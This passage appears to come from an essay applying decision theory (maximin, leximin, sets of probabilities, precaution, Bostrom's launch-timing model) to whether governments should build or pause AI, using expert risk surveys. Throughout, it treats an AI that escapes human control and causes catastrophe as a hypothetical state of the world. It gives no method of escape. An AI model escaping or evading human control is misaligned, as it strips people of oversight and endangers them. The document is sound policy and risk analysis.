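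The forecasting panel's two scenarios are the closest available comparison of Build with Pause, though slow progress is not a pause. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

None of these questions covers how likely a pause is to cause a catastrophe, but the panel's answers provide some indirect evidence. Given rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. Given slow progress, AI accounts for roughly 30% of the total risk, so if it contributes 2 points, other causes contribute nearly 5. This calculation is rough, because medians of different answers don't strictly combine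 this way, but it suggests that these experts, on balance, don't expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes. That would make the third state fairly unlikely.

### Do the estimates carry any information?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave both sides of the argument in one interview. He said of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," but added that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

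One reason to distrust such numbers is that nobody can check them against experience. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but there is no such record for extinction.

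Answers also depend on the wording. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The two questions are not identical, but the difference between them makes a 56-year gap hard to explain. Researchers whose answers about timing vary this much between closely related questions may be no more reliable about extinction.

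Agreement among estimates can also mislead. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. Their median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Human respondents who have read earlier polls may do something similar, which would make a stable median weaker evidence than it looks.

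These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measured probability, but they don't establish complete ignorance. A completely ignorant chooser has no more reason to think AI will escape than to think it won't, and no more reason to expect an escape at all than to expect an escape by a particular route. She must also have no view on whether AI is more dangerous when developers build it quickly.

Optimists and pessimists on the forecasting panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Because this argument gives a mechanism, someone can accept it without trusting any of the percentages. Not every answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, either. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its extinction question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*.

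The range of opinion is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. Yampolskiy and LeCun are both very confident, so neither considers himself ignorant. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many experts in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Experts may therefore disagree partly because they haven't considered the same arguments, in which case they would disagree less if they did.

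*The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges that nobody knows an objective probability of catastrophe, but says subjective estimates are still important for policy. This seems right but incomplete. The evidence is too poor to support a single probability, but good enough to make some probabilities more reasonable than others. It is also uneven, with many estimates for the first state and only indirect ones for the third. Someone choosing on this evidence is only partly ignorant, so she needs a rule that can use the little she knows.

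### A rule for sets of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed such a rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final version 1989). They start from Daniel Ellsberg's version of the urn bets that Sinn discusses. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls, urn B contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and a correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People typically prefer urn A but don't mind which colour they bet on. No single probability for urn B fits these preferences. If the two colours are equally good bets, each must have a probability of one half, and then bets on urn B should be as good as bets on urn A.

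Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information about urn B to settle on one probability distribution. They consider a set of them instead, and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set:

score of an act = the minimum, over all distributions p in C, of the act's expected utility under p,

where C is the set of distributions that the chooser takes seriously. Suppose she thinks urn B contains between 30 and 70 black balls, and gives the $100 a utility of 1. A bet on either colour scores 0.3, while a bet on urn A scores 0.5.

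The rule has its own set of axioms, several of them familiar: ordering, a form of continuity, weak dominance (which Gilboa and Schmeidler call monotonicity) and convexity (which they call uncertainty aversion). The new axiom, certainty-independence, requires that the order of two acts stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure prospect in the same proportion. The ordinary independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act. Maximin violates it because mixing in a third act can hedge one of the two more than the other. A sure prospect can't do that, so a cautious chooser can accept the weaker axiom.

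Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if they follow the formula for some utility function and some set C. C must be closed and convex, so it contains every average of its members. C is unique if the chooser has at least one strict preference.

The five axioms include neither symmetry nor state duplication. Instead, C represents what the chooser knows about the states. The rule is expected utility if C contains a single distribution, and maximin if C contains every distribution, because each act's lowest expected utility is then its worst utility. By Milnor's theorem, adding symmetry and state duplication to the five axioms leads back to maximin, so these two axioms mark the difference between partial and complete ignorance. Splitting a state also causes no problem under the new rule. If the chance of losing control is between 2% and 20%, the total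 chance stays in that range when we distinguish a violent seizure from a gradual handover.

The rule requires cardinal utilities, which the table of Build and Pause doesn't give. Suppose, again for illustration, that the government values safe AI at 100, safe AI that has to avert another danger at 98, a successful pause at 95 and catastrophe at 0. These values keep the outcomes in their original order. The results now depend on what the government is willing to say about the probabilities.

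| Chance that AI escapes | Chance that a pause leads to catastrophe | Score of Build | Score of Pause | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anything | Anything | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2% to 20% | 1% to 5% | 79.9 | 90.25 | Pause |
| 2% to 4% | 1% to 5% | 95.9 | 90.25 | Build |

In the second row, for example, Build does worst when the chance of escape is 20% and the chance that a pause fails is 5%. Its expected utility is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.05 × 98 = 79.9.

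*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes an act that is at least as good under every distribution in the set from one that only has the higher minimum expected utility. The choices in the last two rows differ in this way. In the third row, Build has the higher expected utility under every distribution, so choosing it does not depend on caution. In the second row, Build is better if the chance of escape is 2%, but Pause is better if it is 20%. The government chooses Pause only because it judges each act by its least favourable distribution.

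A cautious government therefore still has to decide which estimates to admit. If it includes Yampolskiy's 99.9%, the score of Build drops to about 0.1, and Pause scores higher however many other experts put the risk near zero. The rule takes no account of how many people hold a view or how good their reasons are. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine which estimates to admit, because it derives C from preferences that someone already has. They also mention a reading in which C is the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, and note that this connects their result to Wald's minimax rule. But nobody has a statistical model of AI catastrophe that would set the limits of C.

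### Precaution as an argument for pausing

Some writers have argued for restricting AI without relying on exact probabilities, usually by appealing to the precautionary principle. In its legal form, this principle calls for protective measures against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces the principle's spread from environmental protection to public health and dangerous technologies, and applies it to the existential threat from AI. The paper uses this to support its argument that international law obliges states to regulate AI, which is a weaker requirement than pausing it.

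*How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators* goes further. Starting from Anthropic's division of the future into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, it argues that precaution requires halting AI progress, while safety research continues, unless the scenario is obviously or nearly obviously optimistic. This is a judgment about who bears the burden of proof. A completely ignorant government could never show that its scenario was obviously optimistic, so it would have to halt AI progress.

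Maximin does not favor a halt in the table above, where Build and Pause tie. The two approaches differ over the third state. Precaution of this kind treats a halt as the safe option, while under maximin a halt is judged by its worst outcome, like any other option. To prefer the halt, one has to think the third state is less likely than the first, or less bad.

*We're Not Ready* supports a global pause, backed by regulation, that would end once it was clear how to go further with negligible catastrophic risk. This condition also requires at least a rough judgment of probability, because no one can call a risk negligible without some idea of how large it is. In the table, the condition would allow the government to build once it had evidence that the first state was very unlikely, but a maximin chooser would ignore that evidence.

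People who accept that AI is risky don't all favour slowing down. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. They could disagree about the value of the benefits as well as about the probabilities. In the third row of the table of scores, even a cautious government that puts the chance of losing control at up to 4% chooses to build.

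The hardest case for any of these rules is a danger that nobody has listed. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual state, r, for whatever the listed states leave out, and assigns it a number, μ(r), for the degree to which it belongs among the possibilities. If δ is the smallest advantage the safe option could have in r, the safe option is at least as good when μ(r) × δ is greater than the risky option's weighted advantage over the listed states. For instance, if μ(r) is 0.1 and δ is 60, that weighted advantage can be up to 6.

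The paper quotes an argument for precaution that applies when one option depends much more than the other on "unknown unknowns" and most surprises are unpleasant. Building AI might well be such an option. If the residual state gives 0 under Build and 2 under Pause, adding it to the original table makes leximin favour Pause, just as splitting the first state did. If the unpleasant surprise comes from pausing instead, leximin still favours Build. A completely ignorant government has no reason to expect the surprise from one option rather than the other. Another government might have a reason, perhaps that people have long lived without a system more capable than themselves and no one has ever built one. It can express that reason through the set C, by ruling out the distributions that make an escape very unlikely.

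## Dominance, separability, continuity and ordinality applied to building or pausing AI

A government that finds any of the forecasts informative will reject symmetry. The remaining axioms don't depend on ignorance, so the government has to consider them however much it knows. As before, Build gives (0, 4, 3) and Pause gives (2, 2, 0), where the three states are, in order, that AI built now escapes control, that AI built now is safe, and that a pause itself leads to catastrophe.

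### Admissibility and a better-prepared pause

Suppose the government can use a pause to prepare, perhaps by funding research on how to control AI. The research raises the outcome from 2 to 3 in the first state, where AI built now would escape, and changes nothing in the other two. The better-prepared pause therefore gives (3, 2, 0), which is better than Pause in the first state and equal to it in the others. Admissibility, leximin and the protective criterion all rank it above Pause. Maximin ranks the two pauses equally because both can end in catastrophe.

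Maximin also ties them with (0, 0, 0), a policy that leads to catastrophe in every state. Strict dominance doesn't rule out the tie with Pause, because Pause is no better in the third state. Admissibility does rule it out, and avoiding indifference between a pause and certain extinction may be the best argument for admissibility. The Hurwicz rule avoids this tie if it gives some weight to the best outcome, but it still ties Pause with (0, 2, 0), a pause that fails to prevent the escape.

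The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Maximin has the opposite fault here because it permits every course of action.

A defender of maximin can reply that admissibility forces a chooser to give up state duplication, since leximin's choice between Build and Pause changes with the list of states. But this is true only of a completely ignorant chooser. A government that rejects symmetry can keep both axioms.

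Dominance may also be rare in practice, since preparation usually uses resources. If the research lowered the outcome in the second state from 2 to 1, the prepared pause would give (3, 1, 0) and would no longer dominate Pause. Leximin and the protective criterion would rank Pause higher, because they give the loss from 2 to 1 priority over the gain from 2 to 3. Admissibility is a reason to prefer these two rules to maximin, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preparation.

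### Separability and a disaster that happens either way

Suppose the catastrophe after a pause would be slightly less bad than losing control of AI, so that Pause gives (2, 2, 1). Maximin now favours Pause, because its worst outcome is 1 and Build's is 0. Suppose there is also a fourth state, in which an asteroid destroys all life on Earth whatever the government does, and that this outcome has value −1. Build becomes (0, 4, 3, −1), Pause becomes (2, 2, 1, −1), and maximin ties them. Leximin favours Pause with or without the asteroid, and the protective criterion ignores the fourth state.

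The two policies still tie if the asteroid is no worse than losing control of AI, because an outcome of 0 under both is enough to make their worst outcomes equal. Nobody can rule out every disaster of this kind, so a maximin chooser who lists all the possibilities will be indifferent between almost any two policies.

Defenders of maximin usually respond by restricting the list of outcomes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, for example, would apply the rule only to realistic threats. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must have some idea of its probability. A leximin chooser can leave the asteroid on the list, but she faces the same puzzle if she wants to exclude remote disasters that follow from only one of the policies.

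The best case against separability involves choosers who know some probabilities but not others. Suppose, in a variation on Ellsberg's urns, that a government can guard against only one of two causes of catastrophe. Experts put the chance of the first cause at 10%. They put the combined chance of the second cause and a third cause at 20%, but don't know how it divides between them.

| Remaining risk of catastrophe | If nothing can stop the third cause | If the third cause turns out to be harmless |
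| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard against the first cause | 20% | 0% to 20% |
| Guard against the second cause | 10% to 30% | 10% |

A cautious government might guard against the first cause if nothing can stop the third, because with that policy it knows that the risk is no higher than 20%. If the third cause is harmless, the same caution leads it to guard against the second. Separability forbids this switch between policies because they always have the same outcome in the third state, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for sets of probabilities allows it.

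This seems a respectable reason to reject separability, but it depends on knowing that the second and third causes have a combined chance of 20%. A government with such partial information can reasonably reject separability, but for one that knows none of the probabilities, separability counts in favour of leximin and the protective criterion.

### Continuity and a pause that nearly ends in extinction

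Let Pause give (2, 2, 1/k), where k is a positive whole number. For example, a pandemic during the pause might leave fewer survivors as k grows. Leximin favours Pause for every k, because 1/k is more than Build's worst outcome of 0. If no one survives, Pause's worst outcome is also 0, and leximin switches to Build because its second-worst outcome is 3, while Pause's is 2. Maximin also favours Pause for every k, but it ranks the two options equally when no one survives.

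Continuity forbids leximin's switch between building and pausing AI when an outcome changes by a vanishingly small amount. The argument for the axiom is that such a small change shouldn't reverse so important a decision, especially when nobody can measure the outcomes precisely.

Someone can accept continuity and still think that the last step, from a few survivors to none, is large because a few survivors could rebuild. She should then assign utilities that stay above, say, 0.5 as long as anyone survives, instead of letting them approach 0. With those utilities the sequence doesn't converge to extinction, so continuity doesn't apply to it.

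A better objection is that a rule that always gives priority to the worst outcome can't satisfy both continuity and admissibility. Violating continuity matters only when two outcomes are exactly equal, whereas a rule that violates admissibility can rank Pause and certain extinction as equally good. Continuity is therefore a weaker reason to prefer maximin than admissibility is to prefer leximin.

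Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, charges that maximin "violates an important continuity requirement". Maximin satisfies Milnor's continuity axiom, but that axiom concerns small changes in outcomes, whereas Harsanyi's objection concerns small changes in probabilities. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, which would require her to fly there the next day. Under maximin she must take the New York job unless she thinks the chance of a plane crash is exactly zero, so a very small change in that probability can change which job she must choose.

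Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. Leximin doesn't help, because it also puts the crash first.

In the original table, the third state corresponds to the crash, and even a remote chance that a pause fails removes the case for pausing. Harsanyi's objection assumes that the chooser can judge how unlikely a bad outcome is, so it has little force against someone completely ignorant of the probabilities but is strong against a government with even rough estimates.

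Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids the jump. With the utilities used earlier for that rule, the score of Pause is

95 × (1 − the highest chance of failure that the government takes seriously).

If that chance falls from 5% to zero, the score rises gradually from 90.25 to 95.

### Ordinality and the size of the stakes

In the version where Pause gives (2, 2, 1), maximin and leximin both favour Pause because its worst outcome is 1 and Build's is 0. If safe AI cured every disease, one might want to raise Build's 4 to a million. But the outcomes would stay in the same order, so under ordinality the choice could not change, however large the gain, even though Pause is only slightly better in the worst case.

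The economist David Kelsey, whom Sunstein quotes, observed in 1993 that this complaint is weaker than it looks, because "large" gains and "small" losses have no meaning if the chooser knows only how the outcomes rank. Sunstein answers that policymakers can often compare sizes at least roughly. In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin picks the first. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death.

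Can people compare the possible outcomes of AI in this way? The philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life for people who are already alive, adjusted for quality, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The paper concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. In its simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of the bad result, launching it raises life expectancy when

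(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The same formula gives very different limits if success adds less.

| Years of life expected after success | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
| --- | --- |
| 41 | 2% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 1,400 | 97% |

In all three rows, immediate death ranks below 40 more years of life, which ranks below success. This order alone is compatible with accepting almost any risk or almost none, and ordinality discards the information that separates these cases.

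The case for ordinality is that people disagree widely about how much worse one outcome is than another. Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live will think extinction far worse than the loss of 40 years each, but both may still agree on the order of outcomes. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and finds that position abhorrent, although Bostrom states that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A rule that needs only the order lets such people reason together without first settling how bad extinction is.

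But disagreement about how much worse one outcome is than another doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless. Somebody who can't put a number on extinction can still judge that the gap between extinction and an economic slump is far larger than the gap between a mild slump and a severe one. People seem able to compare the gaps between catastrophes as well as rank them, though not precisely enough to calculate an expected total.

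The most careful defence of maximin also needs sizes. Rawls thought the rule reasonable when three conditions hold together, and Gardiner uses them to defend precaution against climate change and genetically modified crops:

- the chooser has no reliable probabilities;
- she cares very little for what she could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her;
- the options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

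The second condition compares the size of a possible gain with what the chooser already has, so someone who strictly accepts ordinality can't state it, because ordinality uses only the ranking of outcomes.

The conditions also fit Build and Pause badly. Pause doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because it too can end in catastrophe. Even if a pause were perfectly safe, the second condition would require people to care little about the benefits of AI, and those who expect centuries of extra life would deny that they do. Sunstein makes a similar point about AI regulation. He argues that where the conditions hold, maximin's advice risks being trivial, because nobody objects to avoiding a catastrophe when it means giving up almost nothing. But eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

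### Catastrophes that have no order

Ordinality still assumes that the outcomes have an order. Bostrom lists the danger that enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Suppose the third state brings a permanent global dictatorship under Pause. Some people would rank this above extinction, at 1, and others below it, at −1. Maximin and leximin choose Pause on the first ranking and Build on the second.

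Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, describes a rule for choosing when several rankings are reasonable and none is clearly right. An act is acceptable if it comes first on at least one of them. Building and pausing AI are both acceptable by this rule, so it accurately reflects the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

Stewart also proves that a precautionary principle is inconsistent with allowing even one trade-off. Under his principle, when the chance of catastrophe isn't negligible, a policy sufficiently more likely to cause one is never acceptable against a safer alternative. A trade-off is an exception in which the two policies have the same possible outcomes but the chooser may still take the riskier one. The contradiction follows almost immediately, since a single exception is a counterexample to the principle. The result requires neither precise probabilities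 nor a complete ranking of outcomes, so people can't escape it by pointing out that some catastrophes are hard to compare. It doesn't affect someone who is completely ignorant, because she can't say that either policy is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

He suggests using the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The chooser first keeps every policy that has the highest expected utility under at least one probability distribution she takes seriously, and then uses caution to choose among those. In the earlier calculation with a 2% to 20% chance of escape, both Build and Pause pass the first step. With a 2% to 4% chance, only Build passes, so the second step isn't needed.

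Ordinality favours both maximin and leximin over every rule that weighs gains against losses. It doesn't favour one over the other, since Maskin's theorems for both use it. Someone who rejects ordinality can still reach either rule through arguments that start from convexity.

### Weak pessimism and a wager with one's life

Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them on tails. They would presumably also refuse if the coin might be biased in an unknown direction. For someone with 40 years left, refusing means choosing (40, 40) over (80, 0), and this one refusal is enough to satisfy weak pessimism. The axiom rules out only people who always choose the option with the best possible outcome. Such a person would choose Build over a pause that gave 3.9 in every state, because Build might give 4.

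It is hard to find a good argument against such a modest axiom on its own. But if we add ordinality, someone who refuses this wager must also choose one more year of life for certain over a wager that could give her 1,400.

Bostrom models the reluctance to gamble differently, by letting each extra year count for less than the one before. With a typical value from health economics, 80 years are worth about 1.67 times as much as 40, so a person refuses to stake 40 years on an even chance of 80 but accepts when the chance exceeds 60%. But 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, so she would risk her 40 years for a 7% chance of 1,400. Both models start from the same refusal, but the first leads to absolute caution and the second to accepting a 93% chance of death, because only the second takes account of how much better one outcome is than another.

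Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected to Rawls that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken when the chooser has no probabilities, because she then has no odds to refuse. He allows that a version of it works when she knows that all the relevant chances are small. Weak pessimism favours maximin and leximin only over their optimistic counterparts, maximax and leximax.

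Pessimism can rest on different foundations. Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, defends an uncertainty-averse approach for policymakers who have no reasoned basis for assigning probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, calls this kind of foundation ambiguity-aversion and contrasts it with risk-avoidance, which gives worse outcomes extra attention even when the probabilities are known. She argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that either can support giving the worst case extra, but not exclusive, attention.

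Suppose a government learned that the chance of losing control of AI was exactly 5%. If its caution came only from ambiguity-aversion, it would no longer have a reason to depart from expected utility, but a risk-avoiding government would still give the catastrophe extra weight. The risk-avoiding government doesn't need theorems about choosing without probabilities, because it would be cautious even if it knew the probabilities.

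### Convexity and the partial pause

Convexity requires cardinal utilities, so we treat the numbers for Build and Pause as cardinal here. If the government tosses a fair coin to choose between the two policies, the expected utilities are (1, 3, 1.5). The lowest of these is 1, while the lowest utility under each policy is 0, so maximin and leximin both rank the coin toss above either policy.

As with Sinn's urn, tossing the coin keeps the chance of catastrophe to at most one half in either state. But the coin still selects one of the two policies, so no one ever experiences an outcome of 1 in the first state, where the result is either catastrophe or an ordinary pause. The government would also want to toss again once the coin had landed, so the hedge seems to offer little for a decision made only once.

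A partial pause sounds like a more sensible compromise, and charitable giving offers a model for it. Buchak's *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* shows that both risk-avoidance and ambiguity-aversion can be good reasons to divide money between organizations. If half the money does half the good, a donor who splits a gift equally between two organizations gets, in every state, a result midway between those of giving everything to one or the other. Convexity is easy to accept for mixtures of this kind.

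Extinction can't be divided in the same way. If half the world's developers stop and the other half build an AI that escapes, the full catastrophe still happens. The table below compares the coin toss with three intermediate policies, using utilities invented for illustration.

| Act | AI built now escapes control | AI built now is safe | A pause itself leads to catastrophe | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
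| Build | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Leaky pause | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief, late pause | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Perfect test | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The leaky pause stops only some developers. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground, into the military or towards less cooperative countries. In the first state the remaining developers still lose control, and in the third, AI arrives too late to help. Leximin ranks this policy below both Build and Pause. This ranking doesn't violate convexity, because the leaky pause isn't an average of the two.

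A brief, late pause could be better than an average of building and pausing. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to need it, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his models, the best policy is therefore to reach that point quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years.

His simplest timing model shows how such a delay ends. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. His formula for the best launch date implies waiting until the remaining risk has fallen to

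(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

With death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, and a risk that falls by a fifth each year, the wait ends once the risk is down to about 10%. That means waiting just over three years if the risk starts at 20%, and not waiting at all if it starts at 5%. The model sets this threshold by comparing the harm of another year of ordinary deaths with the value of the extra safety, so it needs probabilities and cardinal values throughout.

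Under the idealized perfect test, the government learns before deploying a system whether it would escape, and pauses only if it would. Like the coin, the test selects either Build or Pause. Because its result depends on the state, unlike the coin's, the test does at least as well as both policies in every state. The tests that Bostrom models are much weaker. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes four times out of five, and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, so a single pass is only weak evidence of which risk a system has.
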